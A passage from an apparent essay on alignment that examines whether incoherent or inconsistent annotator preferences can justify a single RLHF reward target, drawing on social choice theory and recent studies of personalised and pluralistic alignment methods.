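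Asking for numbers instead of yes-or-no answers does not avoid the problem. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) imagine three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's total is the product of the other two figures. The experts' estimates average €103,000 per worker and 30 million workers, which implies a total of €3,090 billion, but their totals average about €3,016 billion. Taking medians gives a similar mismatch.

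Grandi proves that with an odd number of people, majority decisions always satisfy a logical requirement if that requirement breaks down into conditions that each involve at most two issues. Any two majorities share at least one person, whose answers on both issues must be consistent. Three majorities may have nobody in common, so a condition that links three issues can fail. In the table, no annotator gave all three of the majority's answers.

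Strong coherence across issues can prevent this. Baharav and colleagues cite a condition that List called unidimensional alignment, which holds if people can stand in a line so that, on every issue, everyone who answers yes is on one side and everyone who answers no is on the other. With an odd number of people, the person in the middle is then in the majority on every issue. Since her answers are consistent, the majority's answers are too.

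But unidimensional alignment is very demanding. If people disagree on each of two issues, alignment requires at least one of the four combinations of answers to be missing, which makes the gamma between the issues exactly 1 or −1. Even the congressional candidates Converse studied fell far short of that. Majorities among them could still have been consistent, because aligned views are sufficient to prevent contradictions but not necessary.

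Another way to avoid contradictions is to choose among complete sets of answers. Dietrich and List mention a rule that adopts whichever set the most people gave. The result is always consistent if each person's answers are, but when coherence is low, very few people may have given that set. In the earlier example with ten issues, the most common set is shared by only 0.6% of people if the issues are independent, and by about 8% if the correlation is 0.2.

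## The argument that low coherence rules out a single target

Developers can combine incoherent preferences into a single score, but they still need a reason to apply that score to every user. A sceptic could argue that individual preferences don't supply one:

1. Aggregated preferences justify a target only if each of them expresses the person's own evaluative standpoint, meaning her own view of what matters and why.
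2. Such a standpoint shows itself in coherence across issues.
3. Preference data show little coherence across issues.
4. Aggregation does not repair this.

Therefore, individual preferences cannot justify a single aggregated target.

This argument is a reconstruction, and no published author seems to defend all of it. Ghafouri and colleagues come closest. They argue that researchers should establish whether annotations are preferences before asking how to combine them. One of their four signs of a genuine preference is that it correlates with related attitudes. The others are that it is stable over time, stays consistent across wordings and predicts what people do. They also doubt that annotators' errors average out.

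But they say only that genuine preferences *tend* to show these signs, so someone could have a standpoint without being coherent across issues. Their proposed consistency check compares items about the same value, which is closer to checking consistency within one topic. They also reject the sceptic's conclusion, because they think developers need not abandon RLHF and that responses that pass the checks are suitable for aggregation.

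Two other papers reach similar conclusions for different reasons. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) claims that "human values" do not define a unique, static target, because the phrase is underspecified, people's values are hard to infer and the target can change. *Justice After Identity* (2026) claims that individual preferences do not automatically add up to a coherent collective will. Both claims could be true even if everyone's views on immigration and taxes were closely connected.

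The word "each" makes premise 1 too strong. If every preference had to express a standpoint, one careless annotator in 10,000 would invalidate the target, and no method of aggregation could help. A fairer version requires only that the combined result reflect people's standpoints, even if some of the individual judgements do not.

### What annotators are for

Even the fairer version of the argument assumes that annotators' judgements matter because they express the annotators' own values. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators might have. They may extend the designers' judgements to cases the designers have no time to consider, provide evidence about facts or a community's views, or have the authority to decide as representatives of the public. The two kinds of evidence place different demands on annotators.

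| Role | What the annotator needs | Question that suits the role, according to Coyne |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | A good grasp of the designers' standards | Should the model sound excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about facts | Knowledge of the subject | Is this medication dose correct? |
| Evidence about a community's views | A real view of her own, or a good sense of other people's | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? |
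| Authority | A place in a representative group whose decisions the designers have agreed to respect | Should the model take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? |

When OpenAI's researchers trained InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, they used annotators to stand in for themselves. Coyne quotes the researchers' statement that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. The researchers also counted it against applicants for the annotation work if the applicants agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In this role, an annotator's own views are irrelevant, and so is whether those views are coherent.

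But then her preferences don't justify the target either. The developer has to defend the designers' standards directly. Coyne suggests two grounds: a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks to users, and somebody clearly remains responsible for any harm. These grounds seem stronger for a chatbot's tone than for its answers about abortion, where Coyne's worry about elitism and paternalism is more serious.

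Annotators who provide evidence about facts need to be accurate. A pharmacist whose political opinions follow no pattern can still be an excellent judge of doses. If the evidence concerns a community's views, a developer can recruit people who know what their community finds offensive, or a representative sample who report their own reactions. Each person in the sample must report a real reaction, because random answers would misrepresent the community. But that reaction does not have to fit with the person's views on other subjects, because if the community's views are unconnected, an accurate sample will show that.

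The sceptic's first premise is most plausible when annotators hold authority. Coyne compares such annotators to a "mini-legislature", whose decisions give designers a reason to act even when the designers disagree. A lone annotator lacks this authority, but a group might have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the designers have consented to the arrangement.

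However, democracies do not require voters to be coherent. A citizen who votes for one party for mayor and its main rival for parliament has cast two valid votes, even if she cannot say why she chose differently. Knowing that she was voting seems more important than being coherent. An annotator who picks the better of two answers may not realise that she is helping to decide how a model treats millions of people. Coyne suggests asking instead whether the system should be able to produce a given output, which makes the decision clearer. Coyne also notes that few datasets come from representative groups, so most annotators would lack a voter's authority even if they were coherent.

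Developers often leave the annotators' role unclear. The InstructGPT instructions asked for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, but Coyne points out that annotators could not tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own judgement. An annotator might judge answers about immigration by what she thinks the company wants and answers about taxes by her own opinion. Her choices would then look incoherent even if all her opinions rested on one principle.

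### Whether the public should decide

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine the case for letting everyone a model affects determine its standards. The main alternative is to rely on experts in ethics or on their theories. RLHF is compatible with both, because it is a method of putting standards into a model and does not determine whose standards to use.

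One argument for public control is that it would produce better results. People may know better than experts what is good for them, and experts may have biases that harm groups they do not belong to. But people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests. Steingrüber and Baum add that supporters must compare the public with experts at their best and show that the public would avoid similar biases. If people did choose well on each issue, it would not matter to this argument whether their choices on different issues were connected.

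The other argument concerns legitimacy. Reasonable people disagree about values, and nobody can prove which values are correct, so a developer who builds one set into a model may be imposing it on users. Steingrüber and Baum give the example of an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. Supporters of public control argue that such a restriction could be legitimate if the people subject to it had a say in it.

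Steingrüber and Baum see several obstacles. The refusal is not coercion if the user can easily switch to another assistant or buy the meat herself. Every democratic procedure rests on assumptions, such as that votes should count equally, which some people might reasonably reject. Standards that everyone can accept may also be too minimal to guide a model. They suggest combining expert judgement with public participation, and preventing any one system from becoming unavoidable.

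The argument from legitimacy depends on people having had a say, so it would still hold if their views turned out to be incoherent. But it is a poor defence of existing preference datasets, because almost none of the people affected by the models contributed to the data.

### Several priorities in one person

The argument uses "coherence" in two senses. The claim that a standpoint shows itself in coherence is plausible for coherence of reasons, since someone who could give no reason that applied to more than one case would hardly seem to have a standpoint. But the claim that preference data show little coherence is about statistical coherence, and low statistical coherence does not imply low coherence of reasons. For example, the nurse who rejects all deliberate killing has a clear standpoint, yet she lowers statistical coherence in the population.

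A person's standpoint can also rest on several principles rather than one. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models someone who judges by several priorities and regards each one as authoritative. In its example, a woman must choose whether a runaway trolley hits her mother or 1,000 strangers. She wants to save as many people as possible and to protect her family, and she may be unable to say which matters more.

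In the simplest version of the model, each priority j favours answer A over answer B by some amount dⱼ, between −1 and 1, and has a weight wⱼ. The weights add up to 1. Flanigan and Si add up the support for each answer separately:

support for A = Σ wⱼ × max(dⱼ, 0)

support for B = Σ wⱼ × max(−dⱼ, 0)

If both totals are very low, the person is indifferent. If they are high but nearly equal, she is in conflict.

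Suppose an annotator cares equally about candour and kindness, and compares two replies to a refugee who will probably not get asylum. The blunt reply is better on candour by 0.8, and the gentle one is better on kindness by 0.7. Giving each value a weight of one half, the blunt reply has support of 0.40 and the gentle one 0.35. She then compares two greetings. One is better on candour by 0.1 and they are equal on kindness, so the greetings have support of 0.05 and 0.

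The difference in support is 0.05 in both comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model uses only this difference, so it predicts the same nearly even split in both. Someone who changed her answer about the refugee could easily seem to have no opinion even though she has two strong ones.

Other priorities concern the model's behaviour as a whole. The annotator in the earlier example wants a model to be politically balanced across issues. Suppose she wants it to take the liberal side on exactly five of ten issues, and she compares a liberal and a conservative answer on one of them. She would prefer the liberal answer if the model took the liberal side on four or fewer of the other nine, and the conservative answer otherwise.

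If she doesn't know how the model answers on those nine issues, she might weight every combination of answers equally. Her reasons for choosing either answer then cancel exactly. The same happens on all ten issues, so her choices are arbitrary even though she follows one clear principle. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of this kind cannot reveal the most strongly interdependent priorities at all, even if the researcher knows they may exist. They propose such priorities as one explanation for apparent inconsistency in preference data.

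Their results come from proofs and simulations, so they do not show how many annotators think this way. But they show that a person can have a standpoint even if her choices look random. They also suggest letting annotators report that they are undecided, since the learning procedure often needed considerably fewer questions when simulated annotators could do so. Asking real annotators whether they are torn or don't care would help separate conflict from indifference.

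Random measurement error makes even closely connected views look weakly connected, so the claim that preference data show little coherence is unproven, though it may be true.

### When errors cancel

Even if the sceptic is right that many judgements express no standpoint, aggregation might still recover the views of people who have one. The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro defended a version of this idea in *The Rational Public* (1992). They argued that individual survey answers contain much random error, but that errors in opposite directions largely cancel in a big sample, leaving a stable and meaningful collective opinion.

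For example, suppose 1,000 annotators choose between answers A and B. Three hundred have settled views and favour A by 180 to 120. The other 700 toss a coin and split about evenly. A then gets about 530 votes, and the chance that the coin tosses overturn its majority is about 1%.

Condorcet's jury theorem, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician, makes a related claim about finding the right answer. Suppose one of two options is correct, and each of n people independently chooses it with probability p. If n is odd, then

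P(majority is correct) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. As the group grows, the probability approaches 1 if p is above 0.5 and 0 if p is below 0.5.

| Each person's chance of being right | Majority of 11 people | Majority of 1,001 people |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | More than 99.9% |
| 53% | 58% | 97% |
| 45% | 37% | Less than 0.1% |

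The 53% row matches the group in which 300 people have settled views, if A is the correct answer. A majority vote among many people would almost always pick A, but a panel of 11 would do only slightly better than one person. Developers often collect a single preference judgement per pair of answers, but errors can still cancel across many similar prompts because a reward model uses the same parameters to score them all.

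Even if random choices cancel out perfectly, they preserve only the order of the two answers and shrink the difference in reward. If everyone had settled views and split 60–40, the Bradley–Terry model would give A a reward about 0.41 higher than B's. With the coin-tossers included, the split is 53–47 and the difference falls to 0.12. Random choices therefore weaken the training signal on issues where few people have views, however lopsided opinion is among those who do.

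Steingrüber and Baum warn that real voters almost never meet the theorem's conditions, which are that people judge independently and are right more often than wrong. Weaker conditions can be enough, but supporters of public control would have to show that these hold for the questions at issue. Supporters of rule by experts could also apply the theorem to a panel of experts.

The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer. One reason to consult the public is that nobody can be sure whether moral questions have one, so it is awkward to defend the result by assuming that they do. Coyne accepts this kind of reasoning for objective facts, but not for a community's standards, where a developer wants to know the spread of opinion itself.

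The most serious problem for preference data is that errors may lean in one direction. All the annotators who judge a pair see the same two answers, so a confident tone or a longer explanation could sway many of them at once. Suppose 100 people say whether they approve of an answer about refugees:

| | People | Approve | Share who approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled views | 60 | 27 | 45% |
| No settled views | 40 | 28 | 70% |
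| Everyone | 100 | 55 | 55% |

A majority of people with settled views disapproves, but adding everyone else produces a majority in favour. If the 40 people without settled views had tossed coins, about 20 of them would have approved, bringing total approvals to about 47, and the majority would still have been against. Just 24 approvals among the 40 are enough to reverse the result. A larger sample would not help, since 10,000 people with the same proportions would produce 5,500 approvals and make the developer more confident of the reversed majority.

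How often this happens in practice is uncertain, because the permissive lean that Ghafouri and colleagues reported in harm ratings could come largely from the scale's upper limit.

Whether the reversal is a mistake depends on the annotators' role. If their answers are evidence of the public's settled opinion, 45% is the better estimate, and a developer who could identify the other 40 would have good reason to leave them out. If the annotators are representatives with authority, all 100 votes count, just as undecided voters count in an election, and removing the 40 would look like disenfranchising people for being unsure.

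### Rejecting preferences as the target

A different critique would apply even if everyone's preferences were stable and closely connected. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to what they call the preferentist approach. This is the view that preferences adequately represent what a person values, that rational behaviour means satisfying preferences as far as possible, and that a model should satisfy the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many.

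One of their objections is that people form preferences from reasons and values, which a comparison leaves out. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, explains this by distinguishing thin concepts, such as "good", from thick ones, such as "honest" or "cruel", which describe something as well as judging it. When an annotator chooses between two answers, her choice records only that one seemed better, not whether she found it more honest, so it doesn't show what she would think of a dishonest answer that was equally well written.

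Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values cannot be measured on a common scale. Someone may value both loyalty to a friend and fairness to strangers without having a rate at which she would trade one for the other. A reward function implies such a rate even then, because it assigns every answer a single number.

Coherent preferences can also be unacceptable. A racist who applied the same prejudice to housing, schools and immigration would be highly coherent and could give the same answers for decades. His preferences would satisfy expected utility theory, which requires people's preferences to be consistent with one another. *Justice After Identity* similarly objects that a system can satisfy preferences that are prejudiced, uninformed or self-defeating.

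Preferences also change, and models may help change them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a developer who measures success only by satisfied preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects its users from one that shapes what they want. A person can also have preferences at several levels. A student may want a chatbot to write her essay tonight and also want to become a better writer. Both preferences could be genuine and stable, and it is unclear which a model should satisfy.

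Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with standards suited to a system's social role, such as those of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate and agree on these standards. Li gives an example from health care. Nurses may emphasise care for the whole patient while doctors emphasise accurate diagnosis, but both accept principles such as respect for patients' autonomy. Pooling the two groups' preferences could obscure their differences, whereas negotiation could start from the principles they share.

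One reply is that people also disagree about what a good assistant does. Some users want one that challenges their false beliefs, and others want one that doesn't share its opinions. If they cannot agree, someone has to combine their views on the standard, and many of the aggregation problems return. Steingrüber and Baum's worry that people will agree on too little also applies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their arguments as relatively brief and their paper as a research agenda, so it is unsurprising that these difficulties remain.

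A defender of preferences could add that abandoning them gives more power to whoever interprets the standard that replaces them. If a company decides what a good assistant would do, it can overrule users for their own good. Many economists have treated satisfied preferences as a measure of welfare, partly because this lets people judge their own lives. Li explains the usual objection, which is that people may be misinformed or may have adapted their preferences to poor circumstances. These are reasons to inform people and improve their options, but they don't show that someone else should choose for them.

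*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) accepts the criticism of RLHF with a single target but would not leave everything to negotiation. It proposes an objective minimum standard that no system may violate, with room for different values above it. The standard would rule out many preferences that people have. It would also be a limited kind of single target because it would apply to every user, but it would not be justified by aggregated preferences.

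The most persuasive reply, from *Justice After Identity*, treats preferences as evidence relevant to alignment rather than as its final standard. A developer could ask annotators which answer a good assistant would give and train a reward model on their judgements in the usual way. This keeps the method but concedes the main point to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, because the judgements would be useful only to the extent that they helped identify the right standard.

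### A narrower argument that survives

The sceptic can drop coherence across issues and ask only whether people have a view on the question in front of them:

1. If a developer defends a target by saying that it reflects people's settled views, those views must determine which answers score highest.
2. On contested issues, an unknown share of annotators' judgements express no settled view, and these judgements may lean in the same direction.
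3. Aggregation does not remove a shared lean.

Therefore, a developer who doesn't know the size of that share cannot use pooled judgements to justify the target on issues where such a lean could reverse the result.

Under this version of the argument, holding an unusual combination of opinions is not a fault, and the result on some issues can still be safe. If a share u of annotators have no settled view, they cannot overturn a majority among the others that is larger than 0.5 / (1 − u). When u is 10%, a settled majority of 56% is enough. When u is 40%, as in the refugee example, the majority has to exceed 83%. Once half the annotators have no settled view, even unanimity among the rest is not enough.

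These thresholds assume the worst possible lean, so a developer who measured the actual lean could often accept a smaller majority. Repeating some items would help identify annotators whose answers are unstable, though it would not separate those with no view from those who are torn. The narrower argument is therefore an objection to relying on current data, and collecting better data could resolve it.

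The argument also applies only to developers who appeal to people's settled views. A company that openly trains its model on its designers' standards needs a different defence. So does a company that gives a representative group the authority to decide, because it may count the votes of undecided people as long as they know what they are voting on.

Low coherence across issues still counts against the claim that the target expresses the public's outlook. In the earlier example with ten unconnected issues, fewer than one person in a hundred agreed with the majority on all of them. A developer could defend the majority's position on each issue as a fair compromise, but presenting the whole set as what a typical person believes would be misleading.

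## Whether personal or plural targets avoid the problem

A developer who cannot defend one target for everyone might fit the model to each user instead. This avoids combining the views of people who disagree, but it relies more on coherence across issues than aggregation does. A vote on immigration requires only people's views on immigration, whereas a personalised model that has learned a user's views on taxes, guns and abortion must either ask for her view on immigration or infer it from the others.

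In the earlier example, ten issues each split the public 60 to 40. A model that takes the majority's side on the tenth issue matches 60% of people. If the correlation between issues is 0.2, a model that also uses each person's views on the other nine could match about 68% (assuming, as before, that people's leanings follow a beta distribution). If the correlation is zero, the figure stays at 60% however many of a person's other views the model uses.

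Style is easier to personalise, because a preference for short answers can apply to every subject. A model can learn this preference from conversations about cooking and use it in one about euthanasia. Personalisation could therefore please users without the model inferring their views on contested issues.

### A test with returning participants

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested personalisation on 530 people from 52 countries who had taken part in PRISM two years earlier. They compared four versions of a Llama model:

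- The unchanged version had no further training.
- The pooled version learned from all PRISM participants' choices together, through direct preference optimisation.
- The personalised version learned from the same choices, but also had a short code for each person, which training built by mixing shared components in different proportions.
- The prompted version received a description of the user in words, either demographic details alone or those details plus a profile that GPT-4o had written from the person's PRISM data.

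Each participant held four conversations, one on each of PRISM's three kinds of subject, including something controversial, and one about their emotional wellbeing. They wrote an opening message and picked the best of four answers without knowing which version wrote each one. They then talked to all four versions for at least two minutes and rated each from 0 to 100.

| Version | Share of first choices | Rating compared with the unchanged version |
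|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unchanged | 22.0% | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on everyone's choices together produced about three-quarters of the improvement in ratings, and personalisation added another 1.5 points out of 100. When participants ranked the four versions after talking to them, the personalised version had no reliable lead over the pooled one.

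The extra benefit may be small because PRISM contains few judgements per person, often between answers too similar to reveal different values. Changing preferences are a less likely explanation. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written in 2023 about how a model should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But it is easy to agree with one's own words, and these were about the model's behaviour, not political opinions.

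Written profiles did not predict individual choices well either. Given a participant's profile and the four conversations they had held, GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

### Style or contested issues

If personalisation had captured people's politics, it should have helped most in conversations about controversial topics. Kirk and colleagues found no significant difference between topics in how much people preferred any version. However, each participant had only one controversial conversation, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a couple of points.

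The two fine-tuned versions owed some of their advantage to longer answers. Their first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the unchanged version, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose an answer by about 1.6. Their answers were also more specific, more flattering and more like those of a friend, and participants rated answers with these traits higher even when length was equal. The personalised version still had some advantage over the unchanged one after the analysis adjusted for length.

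How firmly an answer took a position had no detectable effect on ratings, but participants may still have cared about politics. The measure recorded whether an answer took a position, not which one, so higher ratings for opinions participants shared could have cancelled out lower ratings for opinions they rejected.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, looked for specific differences between annotators. They trained a program to find recurring contrasts between pairs of answers, such as lists versus paragraphs, and had a language model describe each contrast in words. For contrast j and annotator a, they modelled choices as

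P(first answer preferred) = logistic(α + βⱼₐ × zⱼ + γ × difference in length)

Here zⱼ is how much more of feature j the first answer has than the second, and βⱼₐ is how much annotator a likes that feature. If βⱼₐ varies widely between annotators, liking the feature is a matter of individual taste.

Annotators in Community Alignment differed most over whether they preferred paragraphs or lists, with a spread of 0.42 in the coefficients for this feature, almost twice that of any other. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Movva and colleagues then estimated a personal coefficient for this feature from one to sixteen of an annotator's conversations, starting from the average and adjusting it as evidence accumulated. Using sixteen conversations raised the accuracy of predictions on that annotator's other conversations by 1.1%, measured by AUC (the chance of ranking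 a preferred answer above a rejected one).

This is a small but real gain from very little data, whereas the personal weights that Eldagla and colleagues fitted to the same dataset barely helped. But the gain is in style, and Movva and colleagues deliberately left out political features because a model that adapts to a user's politics could trap the user in an echo chamber.

Another result from Movva and colleagues shows how easily a system could misread a user's politics. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often than others, yet 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the centre or on the left. After reading examples, the researchers concluded that people disliked the theme because it was irrelevant to their requests. A personalised model might infer from the same choices that a user opposes environmental policy,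 then give her answers hostile to carbon taxes.

The known gains from personalisation therefore mostly concern style, or cannot be separated from it. Neither experiment used a person's views on some contested issues to predict their choices on others. PRISM-X participants chose their own subjects, so someone who discussed abortion in 2023 could have discussed it again in 2025. Personalisation might then have improved the answer only because that person's opinion on abortion had stayed the same. A developer can avoid inference across issues by asking each user about every issue, but users would soon find this tedious.

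### Averaging reward over types of user

A plural method tries to respect differences between people without modelling each person separately. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, still train one model for everyone, but they change what it maximises. They divide users into types, give each type u its own reward function, and average:

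average reward of answer y = Σ pᵤ × r(y; u)

where pᵤ is the share of users who belong to type u.

They prove that only a weighted average gives a well-defined target. Since choices depend only on differences in reward, adding 10 to all of one type's rewards should change nothing. Suppose answers A and B have rewards of 2 and 0 for the first type, and 0 and 1 for the second. A rule that maximises the lower of the two types' rewards picks B if we add 10 to the first type's rewards, but picks A if we add 10 to the second's. With two equally large types, A's average reward is 0.5 higher than B's in both cases.

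Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that anonymous choices don't always reveal even which answer has the higher average reward. If 100 people each pick A 52% of the time, the average difference in reward is 0.08 in A's favour. If 60 people pick A 85% of the time and 40 pick it 2.5% of the time, A still gets 52% of the choices, but the average difference is about 0.42 in B's favour.

Shirali and colleagues therefore ask how much information about annotators is enough. Linking each judgement to one other judgement by the same person allows an approximate correction, because the links give some information about how much people differ. If annotators of every type judge every comparison, an exact method can train the language model directly, but it can use only the comparisons on which all types agree. Shirali and colleagues prove that no exact direct method can use the rest. A developer who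 wants to use all the data has to train a separate reward model for each type, which costs more.

The averaging formula works even if a person's views on different issues are unconnected, since each type's reward function can combine any views. But the number of types stays small only if those views are connected. If everyone followed one of two party programmes, two types would be enough. With ten unconnected yes-or-no issues, there would be 1,024 possible types, and most datasets would have only a few annotators of each. A developer could solve this by defining types separately for each issue, but would then need enough data on every issue to define them.

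Averaging also gives more influence to people who choose consistently. In this model, someone who picks A 99% of the time has a difference in reward of 4.6, while someone who picks B 60% of the time has a difference of 0.4 in the other direction, so the first person outweighs eleven people like the second. That seems fair if wavering means a person cares little, but not if she is torn between two things she cares about deeply.

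### Matching the share who prefer each answer

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward function with a weighted set of them. For every pair of answers, the functions that prefer A should have the same share of the total weight as the share of annotators who prefer A. They call this pairwise calibration and measure the error as

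error = average of (share of functions preferring A − share of annotators preferring A)²

If 73 of 100 annotators prefer A, a single reward function that ranks A first has a squared error of 0.27², or 0.073. Four equally weighted functions, three of which rank A first, reduce the error to 0.0004.

To build the set, a developer collects several people's judgements of each pair and calculates the share who prefer each option. She trains one reward function, then adds others one at a time, each fitted to the error that remains. She then trains a language model on each function. Finding a perfect set is computationally hard, but Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set can come close.

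The developer can show users a range of the resulting models' answers or merge those answers into one, let each user choose a model, or pick a model at random for each request, with probability proportional to its weight.

This method needs no annotator identities. Halpern and colleagues criticise methods that group annotators because those methods assume that each group has a "stable, coherent preference vector" that carries over across contexts. They themselves assume that each annotator could rank the answers to any one prompt without contradiction, but they don't require any connection between a person's rankings on different issues.

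However, the reward functions may not match any annotator's preferences. Suppose half the annotators prefer the restrictive answer on immigration, and the same half prefer the low-tax answer. A set of two functions could match both shares even if one function paired restrictive immigration with high taxes. A user who chose the model trained on that function for its answers on immigration would get answers on taxes that no annotator who agreed with her on immigration would have picked. Choosing a model at random for each request avoids tying the user to one combination of answers, but she may get opposite answers if she asks the same question twice.

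The method also reproduces disagreement without showing what caused it. If 100 people with no opinion choose their answers by coin toss, the set will contain functions on both sides, as it would for a deeply divided public. If people without settled views choose an answer because it is longer, the set will reproduce that preference too.

### Keeping every acceptable answer

When annotators must choose the better of two answers, one is marked as worse even if they would have accepted both. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, instead asked people whether each answer was acceptable. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence. One answer might give 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A single target keeps only one date, although people could reasonably accept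 both.

Researchers wrote prompts on subjects that Malaysians discuss online and had three language models answer each one. Three of the 20 participants then marked each answer as acceptable or not, and an answer passed if at least two accepted it. A plural target would keep every answer that passed, while a single target would keep only the answer with the most support.

For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers passed. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, for example, all three participants accepted some pragmatic advice, and two also accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against career obligations. For 41% of prompts, two or more answers tied for first, so a method that kept only one would have had to choose between them arbitrarily.

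The 79% figure reflects how readily participants accepted answers more than it reflects agreement between them. They accepted 625 of the 963 answers they rated, or 65%. If each rating were an independent draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, at least two answers would pass for about 80% of prompts, so the result can't show that participants agreed on which answers were valid. But participants accepted more than one answer in 70% of cases, which shows that they often had no objection to an answer that a single target would discard.

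Three people are also too few to establish what a majority accepts. An answer that only 40% of the public accepts would still pass 35% of the time. Chua and colleagues present the study as a diagnosis and don't propose a training method.

Keeping acceptable answers requires the least coherence of the three plural methods. People need not have connected views across issues or even rank the answers to a single question. They do need a real standard for what is acceptable, because someone who accepts everything helps every answer pass. The developer still has to decide which of the surviving answers a user sees. Answers that are each acceptable to a majority can also form a package that most people dislike.

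### Weighting annotators by reliability

Another response to incoherent data is to give less influence to annotators who seem unreliable. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that each comparison has a hidden true result: A is better, B is better, or they tie. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate the true result of each comparison from the annotators' votes.
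2. Score each annotator by how often her votes match the estimated results.
3. Repeat both steps, giving more weight to annotators who score well, until the estimates settle.
4. Drop the comparisons that come out as ties, and give less weight in training to those that still divide reliable annotators.

At the standard setting, a comparison gets a weight of about 0.88 if five equally reliable annotators all choose A, and about 0.51 if they split three to two. On MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, the procedure raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%, so it discarded many more comparisons than a simple vote would have. Training a Llama model on the result raised its win rate on a benchmark of difficult requests from 43.7% to 46.6%, but the win rate of a Qwen model trained the same way fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%.

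Huang and colleagues used only ratings of helpfulness, where the assumption of a true result is sometimes reasonable. On contested issues, their procedure would penalise people for holding minority views. Someone who has held the same unpopular view on euthanasia for twenty years would seem unreliable, because her votes rarely match the estimated results. If she chose B almost every time the procedure estimated that A was better, it would count her votes for B as evidence for A. A low score may also mean little, since the lowest scores in MultiPref came mainly from people who had judged few comparisons.

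A fairer approach would score people by how often they repeat their own answers, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest. This protects minorities with firm views, but it reduces the influence of people whose views are unsettled. Suppose 40 people always choose a strict answer about refugees, and 60 see merit on both sides but choose a balanced answer 85% of the time. The balanced answer wins by about 51 votes to 49. If the developer halves the weight of those 60 people, the balanced answer's share falls to 36%.

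The 60 people may have thought harder about the question than the 40 did, much as participants in the kidney experiment took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. Giving less weight to people who waver would make the target reflect the views of people who find hard questions easy. Doing so is easiest to defend for questions of fact, such as the correct dose of a medicine, and hardest to defend when annotators are supposed to represent the public.

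### Coherence supplied by a model

A developer could also try to make the data more coherent, which the methods so far don't do. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) did this in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* for groups such as Republicans or the people of Turkey. They gave a language model a list of survey questions with random answers for the group, then repeatedly changed answers, generally keeping changes that made each answer easier for the model to predict from the others. They then put the finished list in a second model's prompt as examples and asked that model to predict the group's answers to new questions.

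On questions about American politics, the second model correctly predicted the group's most common answer 81.9% of the time when no human had supplied any of the answers in its examples, compared with 81.0% when the examples showed the group's real answers.

To separate the effect of coherence from that of accuracy, Mahbub and colleagues randomly altered the list until it was less coherent but had the same share of correct answers. Predictions from the coherent list were about eight percentage points more accurate on both survey benchmarks, with smaller gains on two other tasks. A coherent set of examples can therefore be more useful than a less coherent set with the same number of errors.

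The experiment measured coherence by what a language model could predict, and it counted whatever most of the group had said as the correct answer. It therefore shows that a coherent picture of a group helps a model to predict the group, but it does not support the sceptic's view that preferences need coherence to guide a model. The method brought significant gains for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents, whose views may fit a package less well.

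The same procedure could erase what makes an individual distinctive. The nurse who opposes both abortion and the death penalty has a clear principle, but a model that relies on the usual American pattern might change one of her answers to fit the other. Mahbub and colleagues suggest asking people the questions on which the model is least certain, which improved predictions more than asking arbitrary ones. That would help where the model lacks information, but it might not help the nurse, because the model could be confident and wrong about her.

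### Coherence through discussion

People can also become more coherent by talking to each other. List, Luskin and colleagues studied this in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013) using Deliberative Polls, where organisers interview a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing papers. The participants spend a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts, then answer the same questions again.

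List and colleagues measured how close people's rankings came to being single-peaked, the condition under which majority voting cannot produce a cycle. They looked for the left-to-right order of the options that fits the most people, and calculated

S = people whose rankings fit that order / all people

In the earlier cycle over three answers about immigration, any order fits two of the three annotators, so S is two-thirds, the lowest possible value for three options when nobody is indifferent between any of them.

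S generally rose after deliberation. It rose more on less prominent issues, where people had probably thought less beforehand, and among participants who ended up knowing more. People did not generally come to agree on the best option, so the rise wasn't a by-product of consensus.

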